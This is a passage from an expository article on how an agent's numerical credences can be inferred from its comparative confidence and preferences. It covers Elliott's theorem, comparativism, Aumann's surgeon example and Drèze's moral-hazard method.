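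These cases differ from the contestant's in the number of ties. When there are finitely many events, a small enough change in the probabilities never reverses a strict comparison, so only ties can rule out small changes. The probabilities of *n* states are *n* unknowns, and they must add up to 1, which gives one equation. The agent's ties have to provide *n* − 1 further independent equations. Each of Elliott's four-state orderings has three independent ties, while the contestant has one and would need two. If an agent thinks at least two states possible and has no ties, its ordering always fits more than one probability function. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) therefore treats each ordering without ties as representing a set of probability functions.

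This makes finite orderings awkward for an observer. Their exact numbers come entirely from exact ties, and choices are poor evidence of indifference.

Asking about conditional confidence adds comparisons and may add ties. The contestant could compare how confident she would be in *b* if she learned that the car isn't behind *a* with how confident she now is that it isn't behind *b*. In the table's top row these are equal, since 2/6 divided by 3/6 is 2/3, and so is 3/6 + 1/6. That tie gives the missing equation, so conditional comparisons single out the function in the top row. In the other two rows, the conditional confidence in *b* is higher. Elliott shows that these two functions agree on all conditional comparisons, and the same algebra shows that they also agree with every function that gives *b* a probability strictly between 1/3 and 1/2. For contestants in those two rows, conditional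 comparisons therefore narrow the range of possible probabilities but don't identify a single function.

### Comparing counts instead of events

In 1967, Duncan Luce found a condition that guarantees a unique probability function, even for some finite orderings. *Axioms for Unique Subjective Probability on Finite Sets* (1989) extended it to cases it missed. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence of a Unique Measure Strictly Agreeing* (1976), Suppes and Zanotti found the meaning of Luce's condition hard to put into words, and concluded from this that events are the wrong things to compare.

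They proposed comparing counts. A count is the number of events on a list that happen, where the list may include the same event several times. The simplest count is of a single event, and equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone might expect more members of a group to holiday in Hawaii than in Acapulco without having a definite probability for any of their trips.

Suppes and Zanotti's conditions on the ordering of counts resemble de Finetti's. The ordering must be complete and transitive, the certain event must rank above the impossible one, and nothing may rank below the impossible one. Adding the same count to both sides must never change a comparison. This applies even when events overlap, because an event already on the list can be listed again. The last condition excludes infinitely small differences. If one count ranks above another, enough copies of the first must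 outweigh as many copies of the second, whatever fixed counts we add to the two sides. Suppes and Zanotti proved that an ordering of events fits some probability function exactly when it can be extended to an ordering of counts that meets these conditions. The result holds for both finitely and infinitely many events.

An ordering of events can contain ratios because copies of events add up like copies of a stick laid end to end. In Elliott's second four-state example, state 1 has the same weight as two copies of state 2, and the certain event has the same weight as state 1 plus three copies of state 2. Two copies of the certain event therefore have the same weight as two copies of state 1 plus six copies of state 2, or five copies of state 1. So state 1 has 2/5 of the weight of the certain event.

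Suppes and Zanotti stated their theorem as a condition for a *unique* probability function, but Elliott points out that the condition doesn't guarantee uniqueness. Suppose there are two states, and the agent thinks both are possible but state 1 is more likely. Any probability between 1/2 and 1 for state 1 fits this ordering. We can extend the ordering by ranking two copies of state 2 above one copy of state 1, which gives state 2 a probability of more than 1/3, or below it, which gives state 2 a probability of less than 1/3. Both extensions can meet all the theorem's conditions. Each complete extension fixes one probability function, but the ordering of events may have many extensions. In Elliott's corrected version, exactly one probability function fits the ordering when there is exactly one way to extend it.

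Counts don't let an observer learn more from choices between two prizes. Someone who holds two tickets on the same state can win twice, so a choice between two tickets on state 2 and one on state 1 involves three possible consequences and depends on how much the agent values a second win. Suppes and Zanotti say explicitly that they compare what an agent expects, not what it wants. If an ordering of events has only one extension, an observer can work out the comparisons between counts from the ordering alone, but if it has several, choices between two prizes don't show which is the agent's.

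### Adding a lottery

An observer limited to two prizes can still add events, using a lottery in place of the coin tosses in Savage's method. Suppose exactly one of 100 tickets will win, and the agent treats the lottery as fair, meaning that the agent is indifferent between any two tickets. If the agent prefers a bet on E to 62 tickets with the same prize, but not to 63, its credence in E is more than 0.62 and at most 0.63.

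*Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) points out that a realist can regard this procedure, repeated with ever finer divisions, as an algorithm for measuring credences. The procedure does not require the agent to know objective chances or have numerical opinions, though an experimenter could use a lottery with announced chances in the same way.

The same lottery distinguishes the three contestants if we let the prize depend on either the doors or the lottery. The contestant with a credence of 2/6 in door *b* prefers a bet on that door to a bet on 33 tickets, but not to a bet on 34. The one with 3/8 prefers it to 37 tickets but not to 38, and the one with 4/10 is indifferent between door *b* and 40 tickets. The contestants still care about only two consequences and still only rank events by likelihood. But they now rank more events, and the ranking includes facts such as that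 door *b* is likelier than 37 of 100 equally likely alternatives. This is numerical information in the same sense as the fact that a table is longer than 37 matchsticks laid end to end.

The number depends on adding the credences of separate tickets. If we squared all the agent's credences, the events would keep their order, but E would get a value of about 0.39. But the previous results showed that the expected utility formula requires credences to be additive, so an observer who assumes the formula can exclude the squared credences.

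### How rich the ordering has to be

With 100 tickets, the observer gets an interval one hundredth wide. To get a single number, the observer needs events that include arbitrarily fine divisions. Early writers such as de Finetti and Bernard Koopman assumed that for any number n, there is a division into at least n equally likely events. *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms* (Mackenzie 2019) reports that this assumption fixes a unique probability function, but that the function may give the same probability to events that the agent distinguishes in likelihood.

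Suppose a pointer is spun on a dial. Let F be the event that it stops in the eastern half, and E the event that it stops there or at the exact point due west. An agent that thinks the exact point possible may prefer a bet on E to a bet on F. But dividing the dial into ever more equal arcs would still put the probability of both events at 1/2. Savage's P6 excludes such an agent because it requires events small enough to add to F without changing the preference, and adding even a tiny arc of the western half to F would make it likelier than E. In *A Note on Fine and Tight Qualitative Probabilities*, Niiniluoto found that Savage's proof needed a correction at this stage and supplied the results to complete it.

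Villegas (1964), in *On Qualitative Probability σ-Algebras*, took a different route, which Mackenzie sets out. It relies on two conditions. One of them, *monotone continuity*, applies to a series of events each contained in the one before. If every event in the series is at least as likely as A, then whatever is common to them all must be at least as likely as A. For example, ever shorter arcs that begin just after due north, and so exclude due north itself, have no point in common. If the agent finds each arc at least as likely as the exact point due west, it must therefore find the impossible event at least as likely as that point, and so give the point no credence. The economist Kenneth Arrow called this condition a "harmless simplification".

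The other condition is that there are no *atoms*. An atom is an event that the agent thinks possible, but every part of it is either as likely as the whole or has zero credence. In the example with three doors, each door is an atom. Villegas proved that an ordering that meets de Finetti's conditions and both of these fits exactly one probability function. Being able to divide events finely makes Scott's assumption about lists of events unnecessary.

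Mackenzie showed that Villegas's second condition is stronger than necessary. It's enough that some event containing no atoms is at least as likely as its negation. Suppose we spin the pointer only if tomorrow is dry, and the agent doesn't divide rain into finer events, so rain is an atom. If the agent finds rain exactly as likely as "dry, and the pointer stops in the first two thirds of the dial", its credence in rain is two thirds of its credence in dry weather. Since tomorrow must be either rainy or dry, its credence is 0.4 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather. We can measure its credence in rain this way because it finds dry weather at least as likely as rain.

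Infinitely many states aren't enough without such conditions. An agent might distinguish infinitely many states but be certain that the actual state is one of two in particular. If it finds one of the two more likely, its ordering fits any probability between 1/2 and 1 for that state. Elliott generalizes this case by splitting an infinite set of states into two parts and, within each part, giving every event either all of that part's credence or none of it.

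So an observer can learn an agent's credences from its ordering of events alone if the agent compares enough events. It's less clear that agents do. In *The Measurement of Belief*, Suppes (1974) again questioned such richness assumptions, criticised the claim that they yield exact measurement, and offered axioms for upper and lower probabilities instead. Losing exact values matters little in practice. A fair lottery with 100 tickets gives bounds on the agent's credence in every event it is willing to compare with the tickets, and few decisions depend on anything finer.

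An agent that has never compared door *b* with lottery tickets is a harder case. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* mentions the view that an ordering of finitely many events should at least be extendable to a rich one. But the contestant's ordering of the doors can be extended in many ways, one for each credence in door *b* between 1/4 and 1/2. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* objects that the existence of a richer set of events doesn't show that the agent's confidence has the structure needed to fix the ratios. If the contestant first thinks about the lottery when we offer it to her, her answer may express an opinion she has only just formed. We can also measure her credences using her preferences among prizes of different sizes, without adding any events beyond the three doors.

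## How trade-offs between prizes fix ratios of credence

The three game show contestants, Mia, Nora and Olga, have different credences in doors *a*, *b* and *c*. Mia's are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, Nora's are 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and Olga's are 5/10, 4/10 and 1/10. They rank every set of doors in the same order, so they make the same choices between tickets with the same prize. Now we offer them a choice between two tickets with different prizes. One wins a prize worth 2 units of utility if the car is behind door *a*, and the other wins a prize worth 7 units if it is behind door *c*. A losing ticket is worth 0. The ticket on *a* has an expected utility of 1 for all three. The ticket on *c* has an expected utility of 7/6 for Mia, 7/8 for Nora and 7/10 for Olga, so Mia takes the ticket on *c*, while Nora and Olga take the ticket on *a*. If we raise the prize on *c* to 9 units, that ticket's expected utility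 rises to 9/8 for Nora, who switches to it, but only to 9/10 for Olga, who doesn't.

These choices depend on each woman's *exchange rates* between events, meaning how much utility on one event is worth as much to her as one unit on another. The agent that was indifferent between $10 on rain and $30 on snow revealed such a rate. In general, if an agent is indifferent between "*x* if E, *z* if not" and "*y* if F, *z* if not", where *x* and *y* are both better than *z*, then

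*p*(E) / *p*(F) = (*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*)) / (*u*(*x*) − *u*(*z*))

For Mia, 1 unit on door *a* is worth 3 units on door *c*. For Nora it is worth 4, and for Olga 5. A single choice gives only a bound on the ratio of credences. When Mia takes 7 units on *c* over 2 units on *a*, she shows that her credence in *a* is at most 3.5 times her credence in *c*.

Unlike Ramsey's method, this one doesn't require a sure prize that is exactly as good as a gamble. The observer also doesn't have to assume that credences in an event and its negation sum to 1. For example, the earlier agent with a credence of 0.6 in E and 0.2 in not-E values 1 unit on E and 3 units on not-E equally, at 0.6. Adding 10 to every utility reversed this agent's ranking of a gamble and a sure prize, but it still values these two options equally, now at 8.6, so the exchange rate is still 3.

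### Elliott's theorem

The observer can turn exchange rates into credences only if the observer can measure utilities and the rates are consistent with one another. Elliott's theorem in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* gives conditions that guarantee both when there are finitely many states and prizes.

The theorem starts from two relations, the agent's preferences among acts and its comparative confidence in events. Savage defines comparative confidence in terms of preferences, and Elliott turns this definition into an assumption that connects the two. In the table below, a *step* is the gap between one prize and the next best, and "one step on E" is a ticket that improves the agent's prize by one step if E occurs.

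| Condition | What it requires | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Preferences over acts are complete and transitive. | It puts all acts in one ranking. |
| C2 | The agent is at least as willing to stake a better prize on E as on F exactly when it is at least as confident in E as in F. | It connects preference with confidence. |
| C3 | The agent finds some event H exactly as likely as its negation. | It provides a substitute for Ramsey's coin. |
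| C4 | If "*w* if H, *z* if not" is exactly as good as "*x* if H, *y* if not", then *w* is as many steps above *x* as *y* is above *z*. | With C5, it makes all steps equal in utility. |
| C5 | Moving two acts' prizes in the same event by the same number of steps doesn't change which act the agent prefers. | It makes preferences depend only on differences between prizes. |
| C6 | Within any event that makes a difference to the agent's preferences, a better prize makes for a better act. | It keeps the ranking of prizes the same across events. |
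| C7 | Exchange rates are consistent. If one step on *a* is worth three on *c*, and one step on *b* is worth two on *c*, then two steps on *a* are worth three on *b*. | It prevents different comparisons from giving different ratios. |
| C8 | For some possible state, one step on any possible state is worth a whole number of steps on that one. | It ensures that there are enough prizes to find every exchange rate. |

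The contestants can use door *a* as the event H, since all three consider it as likely as the other two doors together. Suppose the prizes are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Mia is indifferent between "4 if *a*, 0 if not" and "3 if *a*, 1 if not". The two bets' prizes differ by one step if *a* and by one step if not, as C4 requires. If the prizes were worth 0, 1, 2 and 4, she would be indifferent between "4 if *a*, 0 if not" and a sure 2. But 4 would be one step above 2, while 2 would be two steps above 0, which violates C4. An observer who chooses the prizes can avoid this by keeping only those that are evenly spaced.

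If an agent meets all eight conditions, exactly one probability function reproduces its preferences when used in the expected utility formula. That function also matches how the agent ranks events by confidence. The utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

The proof gets utilities by counting steps, then finds the least likely state, which is door *c* for Mia. One step on *b* is worth two on *c*, and one on *a* is worth three on *c*, so her credences in *a*, *b* and *c* are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. Since they must sum to 1, they are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. The harder part is to show that these numbers reproduce all of Mia's preferences, including those the observer didn't use to find them. If an act gives her 1 unit on *a*, 1 on *b* and nothing on *c*, she can trade the unit on *b* for two on *c*, or the unit on *a* for three on *c*, and C5 implies that neither trade makes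 the act better or worse. Elliott proves that a series of such trades connects any two acts with the same expected utility, without needing a prize outside the available range.

He shows that five prizes are enough to distinguish Mia from Nora. With five prizes and three doors there are 125 acts, and he ranks them all by expected utility for each woman. Both rankings satisfy C1 to C8 and give the same ordering of events, but each fits only one probability function. Olga would need a sixth prize, because 1 unit on *a* is worth 5 units on *c* to her.

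C3, C4, C5 and C8 aren't necessary for this result. Someone with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in *a*, *b* and *c* violates C8, because 0.5 and 0.3 aren't whole-number multiples of 0.2. But if the available prizes are worth 0 to 5 units, she finds 2 units on *a* exactly as good as 5 on *c*, and 2 on *b* as good as 3 on *c*, which fixes all the ratios. Elliott needs only one possible kind of agent whose preferences identify ratios that its ordering of events leaves open. He doesn't claim that people satisfy his conditions or that it would be irrational to violate them. Savage's postulates can't provide an example of such an agent, because any agent that satisfies them already has an ordering that fits just one probability function.

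### Which features are meaningful

Elliott relies on the freedom to rescale credences when defining which features of a credence function correspond to something real. A feature is *meaningful* if, for any preferences that fit the formula, all credence functions that reproduce those preferences agree on it. The definition covers all credence functions, including those that are not probabilities, but excludes agents that are indifferent between everything.

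Additivity is meaningful because the formula requires it, but Elliott calls it *trivially* meaningful because it doesn't distinguish one agent's preferences from another's. Whether a function mixes positive and negative values is *substantively* meaningful, because some preferences require a mixture and others rule it out. Giving certainty the number 1 isn't meaningful at all, since it only sets the unit.

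If Mia only ever chose between tickets with the same prize, her preferences would fit her own credences and Nora's equally well, though the two differ on whether *b* is twice or three times as likely as *c*. If the definition were applied to all preferences at once, it would therefore not count that ratio as meaningful. Elliott's claim covers only agents that satisfy C1 to C8. For each such agent, every function that reproduces the agent's preferences by the formula is a multiple of the same probability function, so all these functions give the same ratios.

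The result also depends on the formula for expected utility. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2015 that a slight reformulation leaves only ratios of differences between credences meaningful. For example, we could weight each utility by the credence in a state minus the credence in an impossible event. Adding the same number to every credence would then leave every choice unchanged. It would change the ratio of Mia's credence in *b* to her credence in *c*, but not the ratio of their distances from her credence in an impossible event. Elliott's argument therefore shows that her preferences fix a "twice as much" relation, although a different rule could express it with different numbers.

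### Comparativism and the ratio challenge

*Comparativism* is the view that comparative confidence is basic and that numerical credences only describe it. Keynes, de Finetti and Koopman helped develop it. Stefánsson (2016) defends a version on which comparative beliefs are psychologically real and numerical degrees of belief aren't. Comparativists have to explain what it is to be twice as confident in one thing as in another if the numbers represent only an ordering. Stefánsson (2017) argues in *On the ratio challenge for Comparativism* that at least some comparativists can explain this.

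Ratios of credence can be explained in the same way as ratios of length. One length is five times another if it matches five copies of the other laid end to end. For credences, the copies are equally likely events that exclude one another, and they are combined with "or". Suppose someone rolls a die and considers all six numbers equally likely. Her confidence in rolling at least a 2 is five times her confidence in rolling a 1, because "at least 2" consists of five outcomes, each as likely as a 1.

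This explanation doesn't mention any numbers attached to her beliefs, so it avoids a common objection to comparativism, that ratios can't be real because we could stretch the numbers in any way that preserves their order. We can renumber lengths too, by giving two sticks laid end to end the product of their numbers instead of the sum. A stick five times as long as another would then have the other's number raised to the fifth power, but the fact about the sticks would be the same. Elliott (2020), in *Comparativism and the Measurement of Partial Belief*, makes this reply on the comparativists' behalf before criticising their view.

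The explanation requires enough equally likely events. Savage's P6 guarantees them, but there are too few in Mia's case, because no two mutually exclusive sets of doors are each as likely as *c*.

In Elliott's simplest counterexample, Sally has narrowed the possibilities down to two worlds and is much more confident in one than in the other. Her friend Bob has the same confidence ordering but is only slightly more confident in his favourite. Neither has further events that could serve as copies. A comparativist can reply that the apparent difference between Sally and Bob is an illusion, like thinking that 30 °C is twice as hot as 15 °C.

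To answer this, Elliott changes the example so that the difference affects what Sally does. She now orders three states the same way the contestants order the doors. She accepts a bet that wins 1 unit if the car is behind *b* and loses 2 units if it is behind *c*, which makes sense only if her credence in *b* is at least twice her credence in *c*. Later she rejects this bet and accepts the reverse one, although her ordering hasn't changed. If she shows the same pattern across many bets, the obvious explanation is that the ratio of her credences has fallen, but a comparativist can't accept this.

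This example is a much better argument than the one about the two worlds. Sally's utilities can't easily explain the change, because we can measure them with door *a*, which has a credence of 1/2 at both times, and they are the same. If utilities don't depend on the state and Sally maximises expected utility both times, only her credences can explain the change.

Elliott also argues that a rich ordering can give the wrong ratios. Suppose Sally has read sceptical philosophy and is never more than 99% sure of anything, even a logical truth. Her ordering fits exactly one probability function *p*, but she bets as if her credences were 0.98*p* + 0.01. She prefers a sure $90 to a gamble that wins $100 if a logical truth is true and loses $1,000 if it isn't, because the gamble is worth only $89 with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. Comparativists have to say that Sally is certain of the logical truth,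 since nothing ranks above it, and that her choice makes no sense.

This second argument is weaker because Sally's credences aren't additive, so an observer needs a different combination rule to make sense of her choices. The observer could instead attribute to her ordinary probabilities and a rule that shrinks them towards the middle. The example shows that being at the top of an ordering needn't mean full certainty, but not that Sally's choices would reveal which she has.

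Real people's orderings are often too irregular for the comparativist explanation. In a well-known experiment, many people judge that a woman named Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The event that she is a bank teller has two exclusive parts, one in which she is a feminist and one in which she isn't. These people rank one part above the whole, so "or" can't work like addition for them. *‘Ramseyfying’ Probabilistic Comparativism* (Elliott 2020) develops a version of comparativism with weaker coherence conditions, but Elliott thinks that the Linda judgement probably violates even those. Comparativists could restrict their account to ideally rational agents, but they would still need to explain how someone can be much more confident, or only slightly more confident, that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller.

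### Adding to the ordering

Comparativists can try to distinguish Mia, Nora and Olga by including more than the order of their credences in the doors.

*Conditional confidence* helps identify Mia's credences because, as the earlier comparison showed, her conditional judgements fit only those credences. It doesn't help distinguish Nora's credences from Olga's, because the two women agree on every conditional comparison. They still make different choices, as with the ticket for 9 units on door *c*.

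Assuming infinitely many states doesn't help either. An ordering over infinitely many states can still fit several probability functions, and exchange rates don't depend on the number of states. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* makes a more basic point about this reply. Elliott claims only that preferences are sometimes needed to explain ratios, so one finite example is enough. A comparativist would have to show that agents like Mia and Nora are impossible, not merely that other agents have richer orderings.

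Comparativists could also *add another basic relation*. One common suggestion is independence, which holds between two events when the probability that both occur is the product of their probabilities. But this doesn't help with the three doors, because all three women make the same judgements about independence. For example, "*a* or *b*" and "*a* or *c*" both occur only if the car is behind *a*. Since the three credences sum to 1, the product of the two events' probabilities is *p*(*a*) + *p*(*b*) · *p*(*c*). This is greater than *p*(*a*) if all three doors are possible, so the two events are not independent. The same holds for any other pair of events that are neither certain nor impossible.

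One could also treat the contestants' ordering of the doors as part of a richer ordering, such as one that includes lottery tickets or the counts that Suppes and Zanotti proposed. That could give different ratios for Mia and Nora. But anyone who does this has to explain what the extra comparisons are psychologically, and why every agent with meaningful ratios must have them. Elliott also sees no independent reason to posit the extra comparisons, since the way credences and utilities combine in decisions already explains the ratios.

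He compares credence with density. Two identical bricks together have twice the mass and twice the volume of one, but the same density. "Twice as dense" is a fact about the brick, though we understand it through the relation of density to mass and volume. In the same way, doubling the credence in a state doubles how much the utilities in that state count towards the value of an act. So the ratio can be a fact about confidence even if we understand it through preference, contrary to what a comparativist might object. However, the explanation relies on a decision theory, and a comparativist who rejects that theory can still reject the ratios.

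The comparativist view closest to Elliott's holds that an agent's comparative confidence and preferences together determine their credences. Elliott considers this the most plausible way to supplement comparativism. This view can distinguish Mia from Nora, but only by giving up the claim that their orderings of events fully determine their credences.

### Comparing two people's credences

Nora's credence in door *b* is 3/8 and Mia's is 1/3, so Nora is more confident than Mia that the car is there. Comparativists need to explain this too, but each woman's ordering relates only her own beliefs to one another, and both women order the doors the same way.

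Elliott, in *What is ‘Real’ in Interpersonal Comparisons of Confidence*, reconstructs Stefánsson's answer, which applies only to orderings that fit exactly one probability function. So suppose each woman also compares the doors with a finely divided lottery. Stefánsson assumes that any two rational people are equally confident in whatever they fully believe, such as a logical truth, and in whatever they believe least. We can then compare how far down her ordering each woman's confidence in *b* lies. Nora's lies 5/8 of the way from the top to the bottom, and Mia's 2/3 of the way, so Nora is more confident.

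The result doesn't depend on the scale, provided we use the same one for both women's credences. If we multiply both credences by 9 and add 1, Mia's becomes 4 and Nora's becomes 4.375. If we rescale only Mia's, her 4 is far above Nora's 0.375, but the comparison is meaningless because the numbers are on different scales.

Elliott objects that the argument depends almost entirely on the assumption about the top and bottom. He illustrates this with mass and volume. In a finite universe, the whole universe has the most mass and the most volume, and nothing has less of either than empty matter, the absence of any object. We can therefore measure both quantities from 0 to 1. If we assume that the universe has as much mass as it has volume, we can "show" that the mass of a stone with 1/3 of all the mass is less than the volume of a cloud with 3/8 of all the volume. This comparison is nonsense,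 even though both scales run from 0 to 1. Comparativists need a reason to think that matching up two people's orderings is any better.

They could say that certainty plays the same role in everyone's decisions. If Mia is certain that the car is behind *b*, she values "laptop if *b*, pencil if not" exactly as much as the laptop, and the same goes for Nora. But a credence of 1/2 also plays the same role for both women, since it puts the value of the gamble halfway between the pencil and the laptop. If playing the same role is enough to equate their certainties, it is enough to equate every other degree of belief, and we no longer need their orderings to make the comparison.

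Elliott takes this as a reason to treat credence as a *dimensionless* quantity, a ratio in which the units cancel. An aircraft's Mach number, its speed divided by the speed of sound, is another example. In Ramsey's formula, a credence is one difference in utility divided by another. Suppose Mia's utilities are 0 for the pencil and 12 for the laptop, and she values "laptop if *b*, pencil if not" at 4. Nora's utilities for the same prizes are 100 and 300, and she values the gamble at 175. We can calculate that Mia's credence in *b* is 4/12, or 1/3, and Nora's is 75/200, or 3/8, without knowing which of them wants the laptop more.

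On this view, even the Zen monk can have credences, because having them depends on how his confidence would affect his preferences if he cared about anything, rather than on how it affects his actual preferences.

For agents that do care about prizes, the comparison still depends on the combination rule. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an agent may value a gamble at less than its expected utility because it dislikes risk. Ramsey's ratio then gives the agent's risk-adjusted credence, and the observer has to undo each person's adjustment before comparing their credences. If Mia is averse to risk and Nora isn't, Mia could be just as confident in door *b* as Nora and still value the gamble at only a third of the way from the pencil to the laptop.

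## When preferences do not fix even the ordering

Most of the methods described so far assume that a prize is worth the same to the agent in every state. Savage's uniqueness result depends on this assumption, although none of his postulates expresses it. Without it, an agent's preferences don't show which of two events the agent finds more likely, even if they satisfy every postulate.

### Moving a factor from credence to utility

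In the expected utility formula, if we multiply the credence in a state by a positive number and divide every utility in that state by the same number, their product stays the same. We can choose a different number *a*(*s*) for each state *s*, as long as the new credences still sum to 1. With *q* for the new credences and *v* for the new utilities,

*q*(*s*) = *a*(*s*) · *p*(*s*)

*v*(*x*, *s*) = *u*(*x*) / *a*(*s*)

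and therefore, for every act *f*,

Σ *q*(*s*) · *v*(*f*(*s*), *s*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*))

The new utilities are *state-dependent*, because they give the same prize different values in different states.

Suppose an agent is indifferent between a ticket that wins a laptop if it rains and one that wins a laptop if it stays dry. On the usual description, its credence is 1/2 in rain and 1/2 in dry weather. If the laptop is worth 12 units and losing is worth 0, each ticket is worth 6. But we can also describe the agent as having credence 1/4 in rain and 3/4 in dry weather, if we double its utilities in rain and multiply those in dry weather by 2/3. The laptop is then worth 24 units in rain and 8 in dry weather, and each ticket is still worth 6, since 1/4 · 24 = 3/4 · 8 = 6. On this description, the agent thinks dry weather is three times as likely as rain. We could also have made rain three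 times as likely, or given it any other credence strictly between 0 and 1.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* derives this result for any finite number of states, and notes that the old and new credences may have very little in common. They must agree that a state is possible if it makes a difference to the agent's preferences. If a state makes no difference, the agent may have no credence in it, or it may think the state possible and not care which prize it gets there. (Elliott's draft allows the new utilities in such a state to be anything, but they have to be the same for every prize, or the state would start to affect the agent's preferences.)

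Savage's P3 and P4 don't prevent this. P3 keeps the ranking of prizes the same across states, and P4 keeps the ranking of bets the same across prizes. The agent with credences of 1/4 and 3/4 satisfies both, because it prefers a laptop to a pencil in rain and in dry weather, and its bets on the weather don't depend on the prize. An agent would violate P3 or P4 if one prize were better than another in rain but worse in dry weather, or if a prize's value relative to other prizes changed with the weather. But it can satisfy both when every difference in value between prizes is three times as large in rain. More postulates of the same kind won't help, because both descriptions fit exactly the same preferences.

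### The surgeon's bets

Aumann put the problem to Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987. His example was a man whose wife is gravely ill. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) develops it into four cases. Mrs Smith is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she asks a decision theorist to infer from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. In every case, *x* dollars will be worth *x* units of utility to him if she survives, but the cases differ in what money will be worth to him if she dies.

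| If she dies, Mr Smith will be | Utility of *x* dollars if she dies | What happens to Savage's method |
|---|---|---|
| cautious | √*x* | His bets violate P4. |
| ascetic | −*x* | His bets violate P3. |
| devastated | the same for every *x* | His bets satisfy every postulate, and the method gives her death a credence of 0. |
| downhearted | *x*/2 | His bets satisfy every postulate, and the method gives her death too low a credence. |

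Suppose the cautious husband has a credence of 1/2 in each outcome. He prefers a bet that pays $4 if she survives to one that pays $4 if she dies, since the first has an expected utility of 1/2 · 4 = 2 and the second 1/2 · √4 = 1. If the prize is 25 cents, he prefers the bet on her death, since the expected utilities are 1/2 · 0.25 = 0.125 for survival and 1/2 · √0.25 = 0.25 for death. The decision theorist can see from this reversal that his bets don't reveal how he ranks the two outcomes by likelihood.

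The ascetic husband's credence in his wife's survival is 2/3. His preference between any two bets doesn't depend on the prize, so he satisfies P4. But he prefers a ticket that never pays to one that pays if she dies, as though he thought her death less likely than an impossible event.

The downhearted husband also thinks survival and death equally likely, but $100 is worth 50 units to him if his wife survives and only 25 if she dies. Savage's method attributes this difference to his credences, so it assigns him a credence of 2/3 that she will survive. The decision theorist would give Mrs Smith a figure that her husband doesn't believe, and this time no bet he could make on the operation would reveal the mistake.

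*A Separation of Utility and Beliefs Through Betting Consistency* proposes a finer test than checking only the order of bets. If bets on one event show that a prize is halfway in value between two others, bets on another event should show the same. The cautious husband fails because $50 is halfway in value between $0 and $100 if his wife lives, but $25 is halfway if she dies. The downhearted husband passes because halving every utility leaves the halfway point at $50.

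Savage answered Aumann by redescribing the prizes. Mr Smith would receive either "$50 and the operation has failed" or "$50 and the operation has succeeded", which are different consequences with different utilities. This is a natural description of Mr Smith's case, but it fits badly with Savage's own theory. The theory requires acts that yield the same consequence in every state, so there would have to be an act that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. Gaifman and Liu's version of the theorem needs only two such constant acts, but after the redescription even one is impossible. The redescription also leaves the original difficulty in place, since we could still rescale the utilities of the new consequences from state to state.

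Ramsey's method has the same weakness if the observer relies only on choices. Ramsey infers that an agent has a credence of 1/2 in the event H if it is indifferent between betting on H and betting against it, where the winning bet yields a laptop and the losing bet a pencil. But the agent would also be indifferent if its credence in H were 1/3 and the difference between the laptop and the pencil mattered twice as much to it when H is true. Ramsey excludes this case by requiring H to be ethically neutral, but the observer can't establish that from the agent's indifference.

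One response is to stop trying to separate credence from utility. If we know the product of the two for each state and prize, we can predict how Mr Smith will bet without knowing either factor. Baccelli accepts that this is enough for many economic purposes, but it doesn't help Mrs Smith, who wants to know her husband's opinion rather than how he will bet.

### Dollars or euros

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that if we assume utilities don't depend on the state, the credences we infer can depend on the currency of the prizes. The assumption may seem reasonable unless there is some special reason to doubt it, such as a dying wife.

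Suppose a dollar will be worth €1 tomorrow if it is strong and €0.50 if it is weak, and an agent is indifferent between getting $1 if the dollar is strong and $1 if it is weak. If dollars are worth the same to the agent in both states, its credence in each state is 1/2. But at these exchange rates, the agent is also indifferent between getting €1 if the dollar is strong and €0.50 if it is weak. If euros are instead worth the same to the agent in both states, and utility is proportional to the amount, its credence is 1/3 in a strong dollar and 2/3 in a weak one.

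If we offer an agent only dollar prizes, or only euro prizes, we find no violation of Savage's postulates. If we offer both, the agent violates P3, because it prefers $1 to €0.75 when the dollar is strong and €0.75 to $1 when the dollar is weak. We then know that at least one currency changes in value, but not which. Knowing where the agent shops would help, but that is information about its circumstances, not a preference between the tickets.

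### Keeping the utilities and changing the probabilities

We could rescale Mr Smith's utilities because he uses the same credences to evaluate every bet. If the observer could see how he combines the same utilities with different probabilities, rescaling would usually fail.

In 1961, Jacques Drèze proposed getting this evidence from agents that can influence events, a situation economists call *moral hazard*. In his example, someone offers an archer bets on whether he will hit a target. If a miss wins him $100, he may miss on purpose. This makes it harder to infer the archer's opinion of his skill from any one bet, but it also makes his credence in a hit depend on which bet he holds. Suppose that credence is 3/4 when he is paid for a hit and 1/10 when he is paid for a miss.

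If we halve his credence in a hit when he holds the ticket on a hit, it falls from 3/4 to 3/8, so his credence in a miss has to rise from 1/4 to 5/8, a factor of 5/2. The same factors, 1/2 and 5/2, must apply when he holds the other ticket, because the value of money in each state doesn't depend on which ticket he holds. But they would change his credences there from 1/10 and 9/10 to 1/20 and 9/4, which sum to 2.3 instead of 1. Only factors of 1 work for both tickets, so the original credences are the only possible ones.

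Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, proves a general version of this result. It applies if the agent's credences under different acts include as many linearly independent sets as there are states, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. He assumes, among other things, that the agent loses no utility by exerting its influence, and that the value of a prize in a state doesn't depend on which act the agent chose. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, examines what happens when that value does depend on the act. If both credences and utilities can change from act to act, we can rescale them separately for each act, and Drèze's method fails.

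Drèze's *Espérance morale avec risque moral* also has to weaken one of Anscombe and Aumann's axioms, the assumption that if a random device decides which of two acts an agent gets, it doesn't matter to the agent whether the device operates before or after the state is known. An archer would prefer to know which ticket he holds before he shoots. Drèze's remedy is of little use for identifying an agent's credences about the weather, or Mr Smith's credences about the operation, which he can't affect.

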